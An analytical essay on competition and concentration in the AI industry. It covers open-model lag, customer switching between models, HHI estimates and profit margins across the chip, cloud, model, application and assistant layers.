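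Estimates of how fast rivals catch up depend heavily on the choice of tests. Counting back Raschka's 71 days from the release of Llama 3.1 405B gives the day OpenAI released GPT-4o, which implies that Meta matched it in about ten weeks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged four benchmarks and found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

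How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. It estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind and that the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the best closed model can handle twelve hours of work, the best open one can handle about seven, which is enough for most office tasks but not for a job that needs twelve hours.

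The median frontier version loses half its market share on OpenRouter in about three months. With a three-month lag, an open model of similar quality tends to arrive when users are already moving from the closed original to its successor.

### How investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga compared how share prices moved around the two releases.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
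|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | not yet listed | −35.1% |

The overall market fell by the same amount both times, but different companies' shares fell most. DeepSeek said it had trained R1's base model for under $6 million, excluding earlier research, so investors expected developers to buy fewer chips. K3 was expensive and gave investors no similar reason to expect lower chip sales, but it was a strong new competitor for Zhipu and MiniMax, which also sell models a little behind the frontier. Alibaba publishes open models too, but its shares barely moved, probably because it also has a cloud business and online shops. Contracts that let traders bet on the future share prices of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 1.8% and 5.0% respectively.

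Taboga doesn't treat these as estimates of what the releases caused. Both periods fell in earnings season. In July 2026, chip shares were also already falling, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. He also chose the dates partly from commentary on when prices had moved. Still, the war can hardly explain why one Chinese AI company lost a third of its value while Alibaba lost less than 1%.

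Investors seem to have been wrong about demand for chips in 2025. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, as cheaper tokens led people to use many more of them. Investors' view in 2026 that a new near-frontier model hurts other near-frontier developers most is more plausible, since their models are its closest substitutes.

### Why copying did not work in search

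The closest equivalent in search is the Chinese experiment that withheld the market leader's search suggestions from some users of another company's app. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) describes the app, which suggested complete queries as people typed. It ranked the company's own suggestions together with the leader's, which the company bought for a fee per query. For 108 days in 2021, the researchers removed the leader's suggestions for about half of 2.3 million randomly assigned users.

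Clicks on suggestions fell by 4.6% on average, but the loss shrank from 8–9% in the first three weeks to about 4% by the end, apparently because the app's own suggestions improved as it collected more searches. Buying from the leader gave the company a quick gain but seems to have slowed its own learning. Lei and colleagues estimate that a 10% change in clicks on suggestions changes clicks on the top search result by 1.85%, so clicks on the top result would have fallen by less than 1%.

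Microsoft learned from Google's results as well. In December 2010 Google planted fake results for about a hundred nonsense queries. A handful of them soon appeared in Bing, which was learning from the clicks of people using Microsoft's browser software.

Copying search results achieved so little partly because each copied result answers only one query. Klein and colleagues found that most searches on a small engine are for rare queries, so the engine would have to copy an enormous number of results and keep refreshing them. A distilled model is more useful because a student model trained on ten thousand repaired programs can repair others, and it keeps that skill after it loses access to the teacher.

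But incomplete copying can't be the main reason Google stayed dominant. Startpage, a Dutch search engine, pays Google for its results and shows them without tracking the user. It is about as close to a complete copy of Google as anyone could legally make, yet it was among the engines that together had only 0.9% of American searches in 2020. Most people had never tried it, and it couldn't undercut Google because Google is free. API customers pay for AI models, so a good copy at a lower price can win their business. Copying will probably matter much less for free consumer assistants, where a copy faces the same problems as Startpage.

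### What limits copying

A model trained only to imitate another rarely surpasses it, and rivals can't distil a model that its developer uses only internally. Raschka notes that the closed developers may have reached each score earlier with private models, so the true lag is probably longer than the measured one. In Interconnects, Lambert raises the possibility that closed developers might also pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users. Developers that publish weights for others to host see little of that feedback.

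A rival that copies a model still needs the computing power to run it. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, so a host needs about ten chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model. Large cloud companies can manage that easily, but most businesses that download open weights can't. American limits on chip exports worsen the shortage of computing power for Chinese developers, though a foreign host with enough chips can sell access to their models.

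Price competition also depends on developers continuing to publish the weights of their best models. Meta published the weights of its Llama models until 2025, but in 2026 it released Muse Spark only through its own apps and an API. OpenAI publishes the weights of some smaller models but not of its best ones.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how a developer's openness changes. In the theory, a developer sets its price and decides how much to publish. A customer builds a product on the developer's model before a rival developer appears. Publishing more attracts the customer but makes it easier for the customer to switch to the rival later. If the customer learns little that is specific to the first model, the developer can't keep it, so the developer publishes everything and charges a high price while it can. If the customer learns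 a moderate amount, the developer withholds material to stop it from leaving. If the customer learns a great deal, that experience keeps it from leaving, so the developer can publish more again and cut its price. A developer may therefore become more or less open as its market develops, whatever it once said about openness.

A developer that publishes its model weights also needs a source of revenue that other hosts can't undercut. Alibaba sells hosting on its own cloud. Moonshot had annual revenue of about $300 million in June 2026 and was reportedly seeking a stock market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion. New shareholders may question why it gives away its main product.

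Governments can also limit the use of open models. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in 2025, and a bill to keep such models out of American federal agencies had not passed by August 2026. These bans don't apply to most private buyers, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If Chinese developers stopped releasing new open models, hosting companies could keep selling access to existing ones, but closed developers would soon face much less competition on price.

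## Whether buyers of AI models switch

A cheap copy of a leading model hurts the developer only if customers switch to it. Few people switched search engines, even though trying another one is free. Buyers of AI models include programmers who pay by the token, large organisations that have built a model into their daily work, and consumers with a chatbot on their phone. Each group gives up something different by switching. The evidence on switching is strongest for programmers and weakest for consumers.

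### Software developers

Most of the evidence on whether programmers switch models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can do so by changing a few words of code.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked the daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and examined three launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, customers adopted it quickly and use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released the same month, soon overtook the models Fradkin compared it with, but none of them lost use as it grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without visibly taking customers from other models.

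*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, found the same pattern for Claude. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of its successor rose, and customers later moved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet in the same way. People switched models within days, but mostly from one Claude model to the next.

These comparisons would mislead if a large app happened to join OpenRouter in the week of a launch. OpenRouter was also growing fast, from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion during the three months Fradkin studied. If a market grows fivefold, a model that starts with half of it and keeps the same level of use ends up with a tenth, even if it loses no customers. Turnover on OpenRouter therefore overstates how much customers switch. The ten most used models in December 2025 had about 60% of all use, and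 none of them had existed in February. Some of that change came from customers upgrading, and some came from new customers choosing new models.

Customers also stayed with Claude when a rival looked like a better deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and solved 60.4% of the problems on a well-known programming test with extended reasoning off, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and solved 72.9%. Customers still used Claude more. Fradkin suggests that Claude may be better in ways that tests miss, or that customers stay because of its brand and its fit with particular coding tools. If they stay for quality, Anthropic would have to win them again with every release, but tools built around Claude could keep them even after it fell behind.

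Fradkin also found that the same app typically uses several models. In the coding apps Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and several others. This is weaker evidence of multihoming than it seems, because these apps let each user pick a model, so the mix could come from thousands of people who each use only one.

### Why closed models keep most of the business

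Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models on OpenRouter in December 2025. They found that open-weight models were 85–91% cheaper than closed models with similar scores on a combined index of eight tests, depending on what else they held constant. The often repeated figure of 90% comes from this study.

Closed models still handle most of the use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which used OpenRouter's own records of more than 100 trillion tokens, found that closed models from outside China handled 70% on average over the year to November 2025. Open models had reached about a third by the end of that period. Demirer and colleagues, using data copied from OpenRouter's public pages, put open models at 25% in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December. Free offers may explain part of the difference between the studies, since xAI gave away a popular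 closed coding model for a time and researchers can count free use in several ways.

Closed models lead open ones by far more in revenue than in tokens. If open models handle 30% of tokens at a tenth of the price, they earn $3 for every $70 that closed models earn, or about 4% of the total. A developer of closed models can therefore lose a good deal of traffic to open ones but little revenue, as long as the customers who leave have cheap, simple requests.

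Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for why customers pay so much more for closed models. The tests may miss real differences in quality, or customers may value open models less because of privacy worries, weaker brands and less support. The way people use open models fits the first explanation fairly well. Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than half of the tokens on open models went to role-play, such as interactive stories and invented characters, where mistakes do little harm and customers often want fewer content restrictions. Programming, where a subtle mistake can waste hours, went mainly to closed models, and Anthropic took over 60% of programming spending for most of the period.

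Customers don't all switch to the cheapest seller, even when the model is identical. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model and estimated that a host that cuts its price by 1% sells about 1.1% more tokens. A 10% cut would bring roughly 12% more use and leave the host's revenue almost unchanged, whereas under Bertrand competition, where customers choose on price alone, undercutting its rivals would win the host every customer. Hosts differ in speed, reliability and the length of text they accept. About one in seven produced tokens more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model.

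The estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 0.7% to 1.5%. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for customers who don't, partly on price, so some of the measured response to price comes from the software. Aubakirova and colleagues also report a weak response to price across different models, but better models cost more and attract more customers, which hides some of the effect of price. When Demirer and colleagues did not account for differences between models, their estimate halved.

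All of this describes a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put OpenRouter at just under 1% of the total market for running language models. According to Demirer and colleagues, Microsoft's Azure AI service processed about as many tokens in one quarter of 2025 as OpenRouter did in the whole year. The missing buyers include:

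- people who use ChatGPT and other assistants through the companies' own apps
- Cursor, whose traffic does not appear in OpenRouter's public figures
- large companies that buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider
- anyone who downloads an open model and runs it privately, which makes the open share look smaller than it is

Programmers and startups are overrepresented on OpenRouter. In one week of April 2025, the coding apps Cline and Roo Code used almost four fifths of the tokens that Fradkin could attribute to the ten largest apps. OpenRouter's customers chose a marketplace built for switching between models, so buyers elsewhere are probably more loyal.

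### Large organisations

Azure's records come closer to showing how established companies behave. Demirer and colleagues, two of whom work for Microsoft, found that the share of Azure customers using more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to nearly half in mid-2025. Most customers using more than one model still sent over 90% of their tokens to one of them. The researchers conclude that most were trying models out rather than dividing work between them.

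The Azure data can't show how easily a company would leave OpenAI, because OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure in those years. A company that sent hard requests to GPT-4o and easy ones to GPT-4o mini counts as using two models, though it depended on one developer. A company that used one OpenAI model through Azure and Claude through Amazon counts as using only one model. A company that replaced an old model halfway through a month counts as using both models that month.

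*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* explains why a developer might publish more or less of its model. Its theory depends on how much of a customer's experience is specific to one supplier. A company that switched models would be able to keep only some of what it had built around the old one.

| What the company has built | Whether it carries over to another developer's model |
|---|---|
| Instructions written for the model | Partly, since wording that works for one model can fail with another |
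| Tests of the model's answers | Yes, and they make the next change cheaper |
| Links to the company's files and software | Mostly, if the new model accepts requests in the same format |
| Security and legal approval | Not for a new supplier, but largely yes if the same cloud company sells both models |
| An agent's stored knowledge of the business | Only if the company can export it |

Experience with a model can make switching easier as well as harder. A company that has written a thousand test cases can run them on a rival's model overnight, while one that judges answers by feel has to start its evaluation from scratch. Cloud companies also make switching easier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude alongside other models, so a customer can change developers without signing a contract with a new supplier.

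Whether switching models is worthwhile depends mainly on how much a company spends on them. Suppose moving to a cheaper model costs $150,000 in engineering time and testing, and cuts the bill by 90%. A company that spends $50,000 a month saves $45,000 a month and recovers the cost in a little over three months. One that spends $5,000 a month needs almost three years, by which time both models will be obsolete. The added cost of leaving is less than $150,000, however, because the company would have to repeat many of the same tests to move to its current supplier's next version. Customers may therefore be open to a rival when they upgrade from one Claude model to the next, and much less open between releases.

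Some organisations skip upgrades too. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied requests in late 2025 on AI Ping, a Chinese service that sells access to open models from many hosts. Customers kept using Qwen2.5-72B after Alibaba had released newer Qwen models, and newer DeepSeek versions did not fully replace older ones. Li and colleagues think these customers stayed because they had already tested the old version, adjusted their instructions to it and brought its costs under control. The study can't confirm this because it covers only one quarter and doesn't follow individual customers over time.

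Li and colleagues also found that moving between hosts of the same model can break a customer's software. A host may accept requests in OpenAI's format but return the wrong error code or an empty error message, or ignore some settings. Software that relies on the error code to decide whether to retry would then fail in ways that are hard to trace. This helps explain why a small price cut wins a host so little business. Customers who bought one Qwen model from the official source could have cut its cost by 37.8% by choosing the best host for each request.

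Taboga expects such frictions to determine who profits from open models. He compares these models with the free software of the 1990s, which expanded computing and moved profits towards support, integration and distribution. In the eighteen months after DeepSeek R1's release, use of open models rose sharply while use of closed models kept growing, which fits this comparison.

### Consumers

Trying a second chatbot costs nothing, and someone who reaches the limit of one free plan can continue in another app. Paying users have more reason to settle on one, because two standard subscriptions cost about $40 a month. Search engines are also free, yet few people use more than one, so free access doesn't guarantee that people will try the alternatives.

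Gemini's new users in 2026 must have been mainly newcomers to AI or people who also use ChatGPT. If most of them had abandoned ChatGPT, its user count should have fallen, but it kept growing and reached a billion weekly users by July. Published user counts don't show how many of Gemini's new users belong to each group.

The share of each person's questions that go to their main assistant would be a better measure of competition than the number of people who use two assistants. Someone who asks ChatGPT thirty questions a week and taps the Gemini button once by accident counts as a user of both, and Meta's assistant had a billion monthly users who rarely asked it anything. Demirer and colleagues calculated this share for companies, and it was around 90% for most companies on Azure. If it is similar for consumers, those who use two assistants still rely mainly on one.

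Memory gives people a reason to stay with their main assistant, but a weaker one than a company's software gives the company. A user can ask the old assistant to write out what it remembers and paste the result into the new one. Habit and attachment are harder to transfer. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested even though they could have left for free.

### How concentrated the model market is

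Four estimates of concentration cover different customers and count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du, early 2026 | The whole API market, from indirect measures | OpenAI, 34% | 2,086 |
| Menlo Ventures, December 2025 | Businesses' API spending, from surveys | Anthropic, 40% | about 2,800 |
| Demirer and colleagues, 2025 | Tokens on OpenRouter | 25–50%, with the leader changing | 3,000–5,000 in many uses |
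| Li and colleagues, late 2025 | Requests for open models on AI Ping | One DeepSeek family, 32% | 2,020 |

Only Du's series shows concentration falling since early 2023, and it is the least reliable. Du had no transaction data and estimated shares from proxies, and the data sets behind the paper cover prices, training costs and model features rather than sales. OpenAI's decline accounts for more than the whole fall. Its estimated share of 65% contributed 4,225 of the 4,558 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index in 2023, and its 34% contributed 1,156 of the 2,086 points in 2026. The combined contribution of all other companies rose from about 330 points to 930.

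The fall in concentration is believable because OpenAI had few serious competitors in early 2023, but the current level is much less certain. The estimate that three firms took 88% of API revenue matches figures from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, which gave Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those shares imply an HHI of about 2,800, a third higher than Du's, and a different market leader. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, and survey results depend on which companies answer. Anthropic's stock market filings now give a firm revenue figure, but it includes subscriptions as well as API revenue.

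Du's score of 2,086 counts as highly concentrated under the current merger guidelines. Five equal firms score 2,000, as the Department of Justice points out, so a market split evenly among five AI developers would get the same label as American web search, which scores about 8,000. Regulators use the label to decide when to look closely at a merger, but it does little to show whether a market is heading for monopoly.

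On OpenRouter, concentration is higher within each use than across all of them. Translation scored almost 8,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, about the same as a market split 89% to 11% between two developers, while programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. If one developer handled all the coding and another all the translation, and the two uses were the same size, each use would score 10,000 and the marketplace as a whole 5,000. A developer can therefore dominate one kind of work while the market looks competitive overall. But dominance on OpenRouter has rarely lasted. Programmers preferred Anthropic's models until xAI's cheap coding model overtook them by tokens in 2025.

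Ranking models by tokens also gives different leaders than ranking them by revenue. Anthropic's models peaked at about half of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone was then earning more than 80% of the marketplace's paid revenue. Revenue matters more for funding the next model, and tokens matter more for collecting user data.

Use of open models is more concentrated among developers than the AI Ping figure suggests. Li and colleagues treat DeepSeek-V3/R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as separate families, with 32.0% and 25.3% of requests. Counting them as one developer adds 2 × 32.0 × 25.3, or about 1,620 points, and raises the HHI to roughly 3,640. On OpenRouter, whose customers are more international, open-model use was becoming less concentrated. Two DeepSeek models had over half of it in late 2024, and a year later no single open model had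 more than a quarter. The developer of a leading open model also has little control over its price, because many hosts can sell it. Of the 29 hosts Li and colleagues observed, 23 sold DeepSeek-V3/R1.

### Whether falling prices make models a commodity

Demirer and colleagues estimate that by 2025 the cheapest model as good as the original GPT-4 cost about a thousandth of what GPT-4 had cost two years earlier. The average price that customers paid on OpenRouter hardly changed during 2025, even though such a steep fall resembles a commodity market. Input stayed close to $1 per million tokens, and output moved between about $2 and $4.

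Both can be true because customers kept moving to better models. On the test index, the model behind the typical token scored 0.30 in January and 0.44 in December. In the later journal version of the study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis compare this to personal computers and smartphones, whose buyers mostly used progress to get a better machine rather than a cheaper one.

Developers of closed models also seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. Weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9% of weeks for closed models and 10.5% for open models. Instead of cutting the price of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic launched the better Claude 4 Sonnet at the same price. Hosts of open models behave more like commodity sellers, although their prices for the same model still vary widely.

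Du reports that prices of cheap models halve about every 1.1 years and those of mid-priced models every 1.5 years, while flagship prices show no clear downward trend. This fits the rest of the evidence but is weaker than it looks, because Du sorts models into tiers by price. A flagship that becomes cheap enough leaves the flagship tier, so the tier's average stays high even if the price of a given capability falls. A better test would follow the price of one level of capability over time, as Demirer and colleagues did.

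Prices fell fastest for reasoning models. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 at $0.55. Eleven days later OpenAI launched o3-mini at $1.10, though it had announced the model in December. Du infers that o1's price reflected market power rather than cost. This inference is likely correct, but R1's price would prove it only if DeepSeek covered its costs and o1 was no more expensive to run than R1.

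The evidence fits a market of differentiated products with cheaper versions better than a pure commodity market. In a pure commodity market, models of equal quality would sell at one price and customers would leave over small differences. But closed models sell for about ten times as much as open ones with the same scores, and Claude's customers mostly moved to the next Claude model. A capability becomes close to a commodity within a year or two of appearing, and developers earn their margins on newer ones.

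This makes a developer's income depend on finding customers who need the newest model, and most customers don't. In December 2025, nine tenths of OpenRouter's tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or lower, while the best scored above 0.7. If progress slowed, cheaper models would eventually meet the remaining customers' needs, and the price war over older capabilities would spread to the newest ones.

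List prices may also understate price competition. The OpenRouter averages leave out the large discounts heavy users get for sending the same text repeatedly and the private contracts big companies negotiate. The price cuts and discounts that slowed Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026 suggest that even the most successful seller of closed models faced price competition by then.

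## Which layer of the AI industry is likeliest to concentrate

According to Menlo Ventures, businesses spend more on Anthropic's AI models than on any other developer's, yet Anthropic made a small operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and TSMC, which makes them, each kept more than half of their revenue as operating profit. The table gives the latest figures for each layer, with chip design and manufacturing shown separately. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after all running costs, before interest and tax.

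| Layer | Largest shares | Approximate HHI | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | TSMC 72.5% | 5,350 | TSMC 59% |
| Chip design | Nvidia about 90% | 8,100 | Nvidia 67% |
| Cloud computing | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | 1,360 | Amazon 39%, Google 36% |
| Frontier models | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,100–2,800 | Anthropic −3% |
| Applications | No leader across all uses | unknown | rarely public |
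| Assistants, browsers and phones | ChatGPT about 75% of assistant queries in March 2025 | 5,900 for assistants | OpenAI −160% in 2025, Alphabet 32% |

American web search scores about 8,000 on the same index, so only chip design is as concentrated as search.

### Chip manufacture

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all design AI chips and pay the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. TSMC's share of contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4% (蘇, 2026, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*).

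Those shares cover every kind of chip, including cheap ones for televisions, and TSMC is probably much further ahead in the advanced chips that AI needs. Advanced processes brought in 79% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter, according to 박 (2026), *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. Even if all of Samsung's contract revenue came from advanced chips, TSMC's advanced-chip revenue would be roughly ten times as large.

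A new chipmaker needs experience as well as money to compete with TSMC. A factory prints many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and the yield is the share of those chips that work. If a wafer costs $20,000 to process and has room for 60 large chips, each working chip costs about $417 at a yield of 80% and $833 at 40%. Engineers raise the yield by tracing faults over thousands of wafers, so a newcomer with the same machines starts with much higher costs per working chip than TSMC.

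This barrier shows little sign of weakening. SMIC's revenue grew 20% in a quarter, but 蘇 attributes the growth to consumer electronics, supporting chips for AI servers and a memory shortage, rather than to advanced AI processors. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describes TSMC as having become more open about using its bargaining power. The most serious new challenge may be Terafab, Elon Musk's project to build a rival chip factory. New factories take years to build and longer to reach good yields, so Terafab probably won't affect TSMC's share much before the end of the decade.

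### Chip design

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and an operating profit of $77.5 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026. 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) puts its share of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, at about 90%. AMD, the next largest seller, had data-centre revenue of $6.7 billion in the previous quarter, about 6% of Nvidia's latest revenue.

Programmers have written most AI software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to another design takes work. Nvidia also reserves scarce supplies far in advance. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These commitments leave less capacity for rivals that need the same factories.

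Nvidia's largest customers now make their own chips and sell them to others, which is the clearest sign that this barrier is weakening. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25% of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, about three quarters of it from Google's own chips, called TPUs. Google's TPUs alone are therefore about 19% of the total, so Nvidia's 90% share must be of something narrower than computing power, probably sales to outside buyers. Epoch AI compares chips by their specifications, and a TPU may do more or less useful work than its specifications suggest.

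In 2026 Google began selling TPUs to outside customers, including Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. InterCapital, an investment firm, puts one of Anthropic's deals with Google and the chip company Broadcom at about 3.5 gigawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. About 150 companies are developing AI chips, many of them for inference.

Nvidia's share of AI chips shipped in China collapsed to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect Chinese designs to take nearly all of the market. But American export limits and Chinese policy caused much of this shift, so it is little evidence about Nvidia's position elsewhere, just as Baidu's dominance in China is little evidence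 about Google's.

Outside China the evidence is mixed. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) reported in June that Nvidia was getting stronger in inference, where challengers had hoped to do best. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% next quarter, which would reduce its gross profit by about $4 billion on expected sales of $130 billion. The launch of its new Vera Rubin chips could explain the drop as easily as competition.

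### Cloud computing

Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Amazon's share fell from 29% to 26% over the year and Google's rose from 13% to 16%. The three largest companies together had about 61%, compared with 63% a year earlier in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025).

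The OECD calls cloud computing structurally concentrated, but the market's HHI is about 1,360, well below the 1,800 that American regulators treat as high and below every estimate for API sales of models. However, the index measures how customers are spread across suppliers, not how hard it is for them to leave. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, wrote on LinkedIn that "Customers want their AI to run close to their data and applications". Many companies already keep both on Amazon's servers.

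*AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud margin rose from about 35% to 39% in a year and Google's from 24% to 36%, but gives no profit figure for Microsoft. Weak competition could explain the rising margins, but so could a shortage of computing, which would let every seller charge more. Customers currently want more computing than the industry can build.

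New companies are entering the market. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had a 3% share, and Anthropic and the AI cloud company CoreWeave had 2% each. John Dinsdale of Synergy expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge. Anthropic's inclusion is odd, since it rents much of its computing from the companies ranked above it.

Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated, though cloud customers may have more sellers to choose from. The five largest owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

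### Models and applications

Three developers earn most API revenue, and the main barrier to joining them is the cost of research, which they have to pay every year. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook estimated that the company kept about 44% of its second-quarter revenue after the cost of serving customers. Research and other expenses used up most of that. The strongest sign that the barrier is weakening is that open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones.

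Applications are the easiest layer to enter, because a startup can rent a model and build a product on it in weeks. Menlo Ventures, which invests in such companies, estimated that startups took 63% of spending on AI applications in 2025 and established software companies took the rest. Getting access to a customer's data and becoming part of its daily work is harder, and Microsoft and Google have a head start there.

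Application companies also depend on their suppliers' prices. In June 2025, Cursor replaced a fixed number of monthly requests with a $20 allowance for model use, because newer models used many more tokens per request. Many customers complained, and Cursor refunded unexpected charges. Its suppliers include Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell competing programming tools.

### Assistants, browsers and phones

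Apple and Google supply the operating systems on almost every phone outside China, and Weinberg notes that their browsers, Safari and Chrome, dominate on American phones. Assistants are newer, and their market shares are less certain. Judge Mehta cited Google's March 2025 estimates that ChatGPT received about three quarters of the queries to four large assistants. Gemini has grown a great deal since then, so ChatGPT's share is probably lower now.

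Habit and access to users are the main barriers in this layer. Gemini has reached a billion monthly users, which shows that a challenger can overcome them, though Google already owned Android and Chrome. Weinberg adds that AI has so far increased the use of ordinary search engines and browsers, as DuckDuckGo has seen in its own numbers. If people move between searching, browsing and chatting in one sitting, a company that offers all three has an advantage over one with only an assistant.

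Profits vary widely within the layer. OpenAI lost $20.9 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on leaked accounts. Google's parent, Alphabet, earned $40.6 billion on revenue of $127.6 billion in a single quarter of 2026, and much of that came from search advertising.

### How the layers compare on the disputed points

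The table scores each layer, and web search for comparison, from 0 to 2 on how strongly each factor helps a leader stay ahead. A 2 for copying means that rivals gain little from copying, and a 2 for switching means that customers leave rarely or slowly. The scores are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| | User data | Defaults | Fixed cost | Copying | Switching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
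| Chip manufacture | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Chip design | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Cloud computing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Frontier models | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Applications | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Assistants, browsers and phones | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Web search | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

**User data.** Chip manufacture gets 1 because manufacturers use data from every wafer to improve their process, much as search companies use clicks to improve results. Chip design and cloud get 0 because Nvidia sees little of what customers do with its chips, and cloud contracts keep customers' data private. Records of programming sessions improve models, but model developers can buy or simulate much of the other data they need. Application companies improve their products using data on which suggestions people accept. An assistant's memory helps keep existing users but doesn't attract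 new ones. In search, extra data helps a small newcomer much more than it helps Bing.

**Defaults.** Chip manufacturing and model APIs get 0 because their customers compare suppliers closely. Nvidia has a mild default because programmers usually write AI code for its chips first. Cloud companies benefit when customers add AI where their data already is, and Microsoft and Google can switch on AI features in office software that businesses already pay for. Assistants get 1 because preinstallation has helped Gemini without displacing ChatGPT, whereas defaults in search kept people from trying the alternatives.

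High fixed costs kept startups out of search, but not Microsoft. In AI, a chip factory, a worldwide cloud and a frontier research programme each cost billions before the first sale. Chip design costs less, as the 150 companies trying it suggest, and applications cost little to start. A company launching a new assistant can rent the model but has to pay for the answers it gives to free users.

**Copying.** Rivals can't simply copy TSMC's experience with yields. They have built chips that compete with Nvidia's, but the software around those chips is harder to match. Anyone can buy the same servers as Amazon, but its range of services took many years to build. Distillation and open weights make models easy to imitate, and a competitor can rebuild most application features quickly. Assistants and search engines get 2 because a good copy brings no users with it, as Startpage found when it offered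 Google's results.

**Switching.** Engineers have to redo much of a chip's design to move it from TSMC to Samsung, and moving a company's stored data between clouds is slow and expensive. The largest buyers of AI chips already use several designs, but smaller buyers would have to rewrite their code to switch. Changing models is easy for simple requests and harder for agents, and changing applications means moving files and retraining staff. People can use two assistants for free, though habit and what an assistant remembers about them discourage switching. Very few people change search engines, though doing so is just as easy.

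Adding up the scores gives every point equal weight, which is arbitrary. Someone who thinks defaults matter most would put cloud computing and assistants above chip manufacturing. But no plausible weighting puts applications near the top. Chip design scores low for a layer where one company has 90% of sales.

### Companies in several layers

Vertical integration means that one company works in several layers of a supply chain. Google works in every layer of the AI industry except chip manufacture, and Amazon and Microsoft also design chips, run clouds, train models and sell applications. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish and download open-weight models.

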